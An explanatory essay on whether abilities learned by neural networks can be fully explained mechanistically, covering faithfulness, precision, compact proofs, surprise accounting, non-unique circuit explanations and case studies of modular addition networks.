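# Can learned model competences be fully explained, or do some resist mechanistic explanation?

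## Learned competences and mechanistic explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass from one layer to the next. Programmers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Networks trained this way write prose and computer code, play Go at a superhuman level and predict how proteins fold. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting abilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

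Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, compute the output for any input, and change any internal value to see what happens. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to the position of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Yet this exact knowledge is not enough to understand how the network does what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, introduces its interpretability research with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

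A pocket calculator's adding circuit, by comparison, works the way it does because engineers decided that it should. They even had to decide whether to convert the user's decimal digits into binary, which suits electronics better, or add in decimal with less efficient circuitry. A designer knew what each part of the circuit was for.

A network can also learn to add from examples of sums. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Some entrants set the weights by hand, and the smallest such adder on the leaderboard has 10 weights. Others let a general-purpose training algorithm find the weights, and the smallest of these adders has 62. Both got every test sum right. Whoever hand-coded the 10-weight adder chose each weight for a reason,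 but the trained weights come with no such reasons, so anyone who wants to know how the trained adder carries a digit has to investigate.

Studying a trained network's mechanisms can reveal unexpected details. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) describes a trained one-layer network that adds multi-digit numbers. The network calculates each digit of the answer in a separate, parallel stream. It uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits, and it starts calculating later than it could.

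### What counts as a competence

A competence is an ability that a network shows reliably on new inputs, such as adding numbers or finding the second-largest item in a list. The new-input requirement excludes memorisation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model with a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not add numbers outside the table. A model with a general algorithm could be competent, even if its algorithm were very different from human arithmetic. The ten-digit challenge has 10²⁰ possible questions, so a network with 62 weights cannot have stored the answers.

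The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, which is how well a system does on a particular occasion. A system can perform well without competence, as a student does by cheating, or perform poorly despite having it. As an example of the second case, Millière and Rathkopf cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general circuit for the task, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that circuit and kept its test scores down until further training removed those answers. So a mechanism can be in place before the ability shows in full.

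Some writers use "competence" to mean more than a reliable ability. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who describes competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". In this sense, a competence is itself the explanation of a capacity, so it makes little sense to ask whether the competence has an explanation. The question remains open if a competence is just a reliable ability.

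### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

The modern idea of mechanistic explanation comes from philosophers who studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so as to produce regular changes. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) wrote instead of component parts, component operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects these definitions and several rivals. This section uses their common core, on which a mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour in terms of its parts, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism such as an adder, whose parts do not each do a fraction of the adding, from a heap,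 whose weight is the sum of the weights of its parts.

Two of the norms that the encyclopedia lists rule out accounts that can be mistaken for explanations. First, an explanation must do more than redescribe what it explains. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue explains nothing, and neither does saying that a network adds because it has learned addition. Second, an explanation must be correct about how the system actually works, not just how it might work. The hand-coded adders in Papailiopoulos's challenge show one way a transformer could add, but they are not evidence that any trained transformer adds that way.

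The definition does not require a designer or neatly localized parts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, can therefore propose that researchers study complex trained networks as they would study organisms.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the parts. Single neurons (the units that make up the layers) are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues note. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, the values its units take as it processes an input. Confusingly, researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents the property, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out. Philosophers call the property,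 such as being a curve, the content and the pattern the vehicle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property rather than merely accompany it. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that its performance drops if an experimenter removes it. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If the experimenter copies in the pattern from another input, the network should become more likely to treat the present input as having a property that it lacks.

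The last two conditions require interventions, which are changes to a network's internal values made to see how the output changes. An intervention that removes a part is called an ablation. Without interventions, an investigator has only correlations, and a pattern may correlate with curves even if it plays no role in detecting them.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. Kästner and Crook's main example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit in this network that detects curves and spans five early layers. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into the final curve detectors. This arrangement formed in training without anyone specifying it. To check their account, the researchers built a curve detector with the same structure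 and set its weights by hand. It responded to test images much as the original did.

### Where the gap lies

David Marr (1982), a vision neuroscientist, argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational, concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two separate piles, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition mathematically.

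The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register might represent numbers as decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds 9. It could use a different representation, but some, such as Roman numerals, make arithmetic much harder. The bottom level, implementation, is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register without sharing any of its physical parts.

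For a trained network, the bottom level consists of multiplications by the weights and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people know essentially everything about this level formally. For addition, people also know the top level. The puzzle is how the bottom level relates to the middle one, the algorithm. Several algorithms can compute the same sums, so correct answers are not enough to identify the one the network uses. Nor can one read the algorithm directly from the list of weights.

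An explanation at the middle level of Marr's scheme has to cover what a model's activations stand for and which steps its arithmetic carries out. Treating the activations as the representations and the forward pass (the arithmetic that takes the input through the layers) as the algorithm leaves both out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly calls this application of the scheme trivial, because it repeats the bottom level under another name.

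Marr's levels are kinds of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress, and should not be confused with the relation of a whole to its parts. A circuit is not at a higher level in Marr's sense just because it is bigger than a neuron. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may include components from both. Still, Marr's scheme can help resolve disputes. Researchers who analyzed networks trained on modular addition disagreed about whether the networks had all learned the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored the level of description. Although the circuits differed, the paper finds one shared solution at a more abstract level.

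### How it works and how it came about

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished explanations that give a thing's causal history from explanations that describe its inner workings. The first kind is easy to mistake for an account of the mechanism. For example, we can explain why a balloon expands by saying that someone heated it or that its molecules now move faster and strike the skin harder, and both are good explanations, but they answer different questions.

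A network's causal history is its training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through this code than through the properties that training produces. They may be right, but someone who knew the code and every training image could still be unable to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Similarly, Papailiopoulos points out that hand-coded adders can be smaller than trained ones because a training algorithm does not have to be able to find them. This explains the size of the trained adders, but not how they add.

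Even the phrase "the network's algorithm" has this ambiguity. Some researchers have applied Marr's levels to the learning process, using "algorithm" to mean the training procedure, which people wrote and understand. The cases where mechanistic explanation is in doubt all concern the algorithm that training produced.

### Four questions about explanation

The claim that a competence resists mechanistic explanation could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

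A competence might resist mechanistic explanation because no such explanation exists. The forward pass always explains the output in a trivial sense, but a substantive explanation also requires parts of the network that carry out identifiable steps. The one-layer adder has such parts, digit streams that each have their own algorithm, but there is no obvious guarantee that every competence divides up this way. If one doesn't, there is no explanation to find at the middle level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* notes that advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have similarly argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. A competence with several explanations doesn't resist explanation in this sense. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think that different ways of dividing it up may serve different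 purposes.

A second possibility is that an explanation exists but is no shorter than the network. The curve detector is encouraging because it involves more than 50,000 weights, yet its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences. A network trained on examples with random labels is at the other extreme. It can memorise the examples, but there is no rule to extract, so an account of its answers would have to list them. Such a network has no competence in the sense defined above, but a real competence might lie between these extremes, with a few general rules and a very long list of exceptions. It would resist explanation in the sense that one could describe it fully but not summarise it without loss.

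Another possibility is that complete explanations exist but take too long to find. Even a short explanation can be very hard to find, just as the two prime factors of an enormous number fit on one line but may take impractically long to compute. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic research may demand far more time and labour than other ways of explaining AI systems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, described his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on today's models and tie to concrete safety goals. This judgement about where effort is most useful gives some reason to think that complete explanations of large models currently take a great deal of work to find, which better tools could change, but very little reason to think that none exist.

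Finally, there might be an explanation that researchers could find and write down but that no person could follow. One small transformer that learned modular addition used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into waves. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers understood this only in retrospect. They were able to understand it because mathematicians already had the concepts. Networks that predict protein structures, however, do something that people cannot, and their intermediate steps may not correspond to any concept that people have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, a view they call explanatory optimism, which would mean that this obstacle is not permanent. Resistance in this sense also depends on the reader, since an explanation that a newcomer cannot follow may be routine for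 a specialist.

Length and intelligibility are particularly easy to confuse. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original but harder to read, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, so brevity does not ensure understanding. A long text can still be intelligible. The source code of a large operating system is too long for one person to hold in mind, yet a competent programmer can follow any page of it.

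Calling a competence "irreducible" can mean that it has no explanation, no short explanation, none that people can find, or none that people can understand. The term is of little use unless the speaker specifies which. For instance, the argument that large networks contain too much detail to summarise is about the length of an explanation. It does not support the claim that the networks have no mechanism, and may even depend on their having one with a great many parts.

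## What a full explanation would have to do

Deciding whether a competence has a full explanation requires a standard for what counts as full. As with addition, an explanation must do more than match the network's outputs.

### Faithfulness

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two bits, A and B, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, then output 1 if both checks succeed. Another way is to check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the same output on all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell from outputs alone which one a network uses.

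They differ in their intermediate values. The "at least one" check gives 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 when both bits are 1, whereas the "A but not B" check gives 0 both times. An experimenter can therefore tell the procedures apart by running the network with both bits at 0, but overwriting the result of the first check with the result it would have had if both bits were 1. If the network uses the either-but-not-both procedure, both checks now give 1 and the output changes from 0 to 1. If it uses the two-cases procedure, the overwrite changes nothing and the output stays at 0. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed algorithm by how often it correctly predicts the network's output after such interventions.

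Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also gets the steps right. They define the degree of explanatory faithfulness by how closely the intermediate values the account gives for each layer match the network's activations over some range of inputs. An account of how a language model adds therefore does not have to cover how the model translates French.

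The steps a network takes matter even to someone who only cares about behaviour, because for most tasks nobody can test every input. Suppose a network has to find the largest number in a list, and every test list is in increasing order. Picking the largest number and picking the last number would then give the same answers. Someone who knew which of these the network does could predict its answer for an unsorted list.

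In practice, it is hard to say when the steps match. Activations are long lists of decimals, while the steps of an explanation are statements such as "at least one bit is 1". Comparing them requires a translation that assigns activations to steps. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a translation is acceptable, roughly, if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a common language for the field and a guard against "just-so" stories, which have no connection to a model's internal workings. But the theory has a serious gap, because it does not limit how complicated the translation may be.

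### Precision

Even a good translation leaves small mismatches, because trained networks rarely carry out a tidy algorithm exactly. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that there is "no such thing as interpreting a neural network", only interpreting it at a given scale of precision.

Vaintrob illustrates the point with two absurd extremes. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Statistics about runs of three or four words account for almost all of the difference in loss between a network with random weights and a version of the Llama language model with 80 billion weights. By that measure, a table of these statistics, which a personal computer could compile, explains Llama. But the table predicts text worse than GPT-1, an early and very small language model, so the little it leaves unexplained must include nearly everything that people value in Llama.

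At the other extreme, one could demand an explanation of all the noise in a network. The exact weights of a network that recognises cats depend partly on dirt on the cats' fur in its training photographs, its random starting weights, and the order of the training examples. Many networks are also built from straight-line pieces, so they can only approximate a smooth curve. We could fail to explain such details and still understand how the network recognises cats.

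Vaintrob thinks that explaining everything that helps the network do well is still too much to ask. Networks often seem to generalise with only a fraction of their capacity, and they can use the rest to memorise individual training examples. Each memorised example improves the training loss slightly, so each would need its own explanation. One could instead explain only what helps on new data, which fits the idea that a competence is an ability to handle new inputs, but memorising and generalising are hard to separate. If fans of an obscure story copy a passage from it to a few dozen websites, the passage will probably turn up in both the training data and the test data. A circuit that has memorised the passage then helps on the test data, although reciting one passage is hardly a general ability.

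"Fully explained" needs a tolerance, as a measurement does. One might say that an explanation accounts for a network's performance down to a certain loss, and compare it only with other explanations at that level. For explanations of a single phenomenon inside a large model, Vaintrob suggests testing whether the finding also holds in weaker versions of the model, such as snapshots from earlier in its training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one also has to choose a metric for precision, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a safety-critical system will behave takes more precision than steering it roughly. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, have since proposed a research agenda along these lines in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). They start from the idea that networks organise information at many scales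 because natural data are structured that way.

Full explanations may still exist, but anyone who says that some competence resists full explanation has to name a scale too. The claim that the last traces of training noise have no explanation beyond the arithmetic is probably true but not very interesting. It would be much more surprising if no account in terms of parts and steps could explain the things Llama does better than a table of word statistics.

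### Economy

A list of every activation on every input would be perfectly faithful and precise, but it would explain nothing. A good explanation should also save work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this saving in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. They then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it took.

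One can always prove such a bound by running the network on every list, without understanding how it works. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. One can also prove without any computation that the accuracy is at least 0%. Understanding the network helps to prove a bound above 0% with fewer operations than running it on every list.

Each network has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the positions in the list. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and copies what it attends to into the output, so the network normally outputs the largest number. Even this simple description is approximate, because the head does not reliably copy numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in ten thousand.

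Gross and colleagues used this account to write shorter proofs. Attention takes a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers each, must also be right on the lists that mix them. One proof therefore checks only the simpler lists. It also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, which makes little difference because order hardly affects these networks. Even shorter proofs use the whole account. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so these proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about them.

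The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many values one would still have to observe to describe a network's behaviour completely, given the structure the proof relies on.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check only simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
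| Use the whole account | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but understanding the network improved this tradeoff. The shortest proof in the table uses the finding that some parts of the network's computation barely vary. Without that step, a proof of about the same length could guarantee only 34.9%. Faithfulness also mattered, since proofs that treat attention as a pure response to size gave tighter guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising approach because they take account of several virtues of a good explanation at once.

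Noise was the main obstacle. Simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention separately introduced only small errors, but a proof has to hold in the worst case, so it had to allow for these errors combining in the most harmful way possible. This allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, part of the reason a network performs well may have no short proof.

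The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no hidden structure until someone finds some. For example, to estimate how often the digit 0 appears in pi, one can treat the digits as random and answer one in ten, without proving that they contain no pattern. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they say that simple curve detectors feed into a later one, they assume that no other neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one that does. ARC estimated the accuracy of the largest-number networks by roughly following the 95.3% proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy. However, new evidence can overturn such an estimate,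 but not a proof.

ARC now calls this a mechanistic estimate, which its *AlgZoo* defines as an estimate deduced from the model's structure. Running a network on random inputs and counting the correct answers also yields an estimate, but it only generalises from examples and doesn't explain why the accuracy is what it is. A mechanistic estimate may be poor. For example, one might deduce an accuracy of 10% knowing only that a network has to choose between ten options. A natural way to judge an estimate is by its error for a given amount of computation, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* develops the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match random sampling by this measure.

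Surprise accounting is a stricter test. It asks how surprising a network's success still is once one has the explanation, and measures the answer in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of coincidences it relies on, where something worked out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the model's success would still seem to someone who accepts the explanation.

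Suppose that a program takes 10 bits as input and outputs 1 for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin toss, its outputs are like 1,024 heads in a row, which is 1,024 bits of surprise. If we then look inside and see that the program computes "x or not x", where x is one of the input bits, the outputs are no longer surprising, because this expression is always true. A few coincidences remain in the program itself. It uses "or" where it could have used "and" (1 bit), both sides happen to read the same input bit (about 3.3 bits), and exactly one side has a "not" (1 bit). These add up to about 5 bits of surprise, down from 1,024.

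A table of all the outputs would not have helped, because it would list 1,024 entries that all happen to be 1 for no apparent reason. The surprise would only move from one part of the sum to the other.

ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes 8 bits and always outputs 1, which gives 256 bits of surprise before any explanation. Noticing that the final gate is an "or" reduces the total to 107.25 bits, because an "or" gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing a pattern in the "not" gates reduces it only to 107.17. Also noticing that every "and" in the top half of the circuit matches an "or" in the bottom half, and vice versa, reduces it to 23. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, so the whole circuit computes "x or not x". This final explanation depends on the pattern in the "not" gates, even though noticing that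 pattern reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A small reduction from a partial explanation is therefore weak evidence that a line of investigation will fail.

Because it is hard to know when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. ARC had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. This number cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. If a network has simply memorised facts, and no explanation has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, ARC accepts the lookup table as good enough.

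This is the clearest definition of "full" anyone has offered, but the numbers depend on what one chooses to treat as a coin toss. Someone who expected most programs to output a constant would find the ten-bit program much less surprising. It is also hard to say exactly how much selection a training run performed. Finally, the standard does not require that a person be able to follow the explanation. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not" as interpretability.

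### Uniqueness

Most people would expect there to be one right answer to how a particular network computes XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests lead to a single answer. They trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

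One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron's activation is low when neither input bit is 1, medium when exactly one is, and high when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count medium and high as 1, and "and" if we count only high as 1. The activations alone don't determine which reading to use.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with the either-but-not-both procedure and the two-cases procedure and searching the network for places where each might be at work. They found 159 placements that passed the interchange interventions perfectly, including placements of both procedures. Interchange interventions can distinguish these procedures in principle, but they failed to do so here because the experimenter can choose which neurons, and which ranges of activation, stand for each step.

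As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs apart from noise, which gives the tests little data. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has shown that it goes away in large language models.

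*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a broader result about the translations that causal abstraction relies on. If any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem requires conditions that the researchers consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input and must be able to give rise to every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

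If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can in effect recover the input and compute the value the algorithm would have at that point. The translation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a language model has to work out who receives something. After a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The researchers took untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task, and trained flexible translations between these models and a simple algorithm for it. On examples not used in this training, the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that a network uses the algorithm, or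 even that it has the competence.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can do little more than rotate the space of activations. With these, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained network. But there is good evidence that networks represent some properties in non-linear ways, which a linear translation could miss, and this is the dilemma in the paper's title. A better remedy might be to count the complexity of the translation as part of the explanation, as surprise accounting counts coincidences. The experiments give this idea some support, because simpler translations were enough as training went on. But how to weigh complexity against accuracy is still unsettled. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who trained separate programs to read properties off a network's activations faced the same trade-off years ago and never resolved it.

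There is a strong case that having many valid explanations of a behaviour is a failure of explanation. Méloux and colleagues kept both the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed, and their explanations still differed on which steps the network takes or where it takes them. Different purposes or levels of description therefore can't account for the differences. If tens of thousands of explanations pass a test, passing it is very little evidence for any one of them. The problem also arises outside artificial examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams analysed the same model and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single underlying explanation and that researchers should aim to find it.

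The opposite answer is that an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network, and that several explanations can do this equally well. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this view of explanation defensible, and it is surely enough for many practical purposes. It is less satisfying as an answer to how a network performs a task, because a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify the parts and steps the network actually uses.

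Some of the explanations may be compatible, though. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR alone, but the intact network may use several of them together, in which case the correct explanation would include every circuit it uses. Testing each circuit with the rest of the network removed cannot show whether the circuits work together. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation has to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

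Such tests would probably eliminate many of the candidates. If incompatible algorithms remained, there might be no fact about which one the network uses. The competence could still be fully explained by describing what the remaining algorithms have in common, as researchers did when they found one abstract solution behind the different circuits for modular addition.

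## Small networks: what has been explained and what has not

Researchers have probably explained modular addition more thoroughly than any other ability. A network receives two whole numbers and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number, such as 12 on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task, with 113 as the fixed number. The network saw 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions in training and eventually got nearly all the others right too. They reported that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm. Later researchers have confirmed much of their account, filled a gap in it and disputed one of its steps.

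### Adding on a circle

The network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. A point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. So 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 1, which is at 30°.

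The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result, and outputs the answer with the highest score. In the example, 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart. A wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could put it ahead. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, respectively. If the circles count equally, the right answer totals 5, while a number one above or below it totals about −2.

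The evidence for this account came partly from interventions. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the explanation left out were mostly hurting performance.

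### Clocks and pizzas

The formulas above multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it lets one input control how much weight another receives. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with constant attention, so that the network could only average the two points. These networks also learned modular addition perfectly (with 59 as the fixed number), but seemed to use a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues called the first algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

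The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 all equal 1. Seen from the centre of the clock, the midpoints of these pairs lie in the directions 15°, 195° and 15°, so they are all on one straight line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. To find the answer, the network has to double the direction of the midpoint. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.

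The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and their midpoints are so near the centre that small errors matter. Using several circles together fixes this, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

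Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell which algorithm a network had learned. A pizza network should be less confident the closer its two inputs are to being opposite, whereas a clock network's confidence should not depend on this. For single circles taken from a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They then varied how much of the attention could depend on the input, and found a sharp switch from pizzas to clocks as that share increased.

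Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm. By their rather strict test, only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks for later study. So the well-known explanations of modular addition came from a selected minority of the networks that had learned it.

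*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* has since cast doubt on the distinction between clocks and pizzas. It finds that both share a solution that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. A circle in the network gives less precise information, narrowing the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. A few circles are enough to identify the answer, because the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

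In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed all the neurons that work on one circle as a group, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at neurons one at a time. They studied hundreds of networks this way, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both published networks contained the same flat disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

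If they are right, the original explanation was correct about the beginning and end of the computation but wrong about a step in the middle, even though it had passed its ablation tests. This is a real case of the problem that the XOR experiments raised. One possible remedy is to take a broader set of measurements on many networks, which here favoured one of the two accounts.

### The step that stayed a lookup table

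Neither of the 2023 papers explained how the neurons compute their outputs. Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues showed that this layer doubles the angle, but they did so by running it on every possible input, so their explanation of the layer is no shorter than a table of its outputs.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in pizza networks. Each neuron applies ReLU, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron works mainly on one circle and responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction φ. It then raises the scores of answers near 2φ, so the doubling is built into every neuron's weights. For a typical circle, the output angle almost exactly matched twice the input angle.

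A single neuron gives a crude result, because it responds to half of all directions and always favours the same answers. But the preferred directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle, and adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 − φ)] · cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

Here φ runs once around the circle, θ is the angle of the right answer, and γ is the angle of the answer being scored. The right-hand side is largest when γ equals θ, so the right answer gets the highest score.

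When people have no formula for the area under a curve, they often estimate it by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. This is called numerical integration, and each neuron in the network supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the result would be exact. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons shared between four circles came within 3% to 5% of the exact result.

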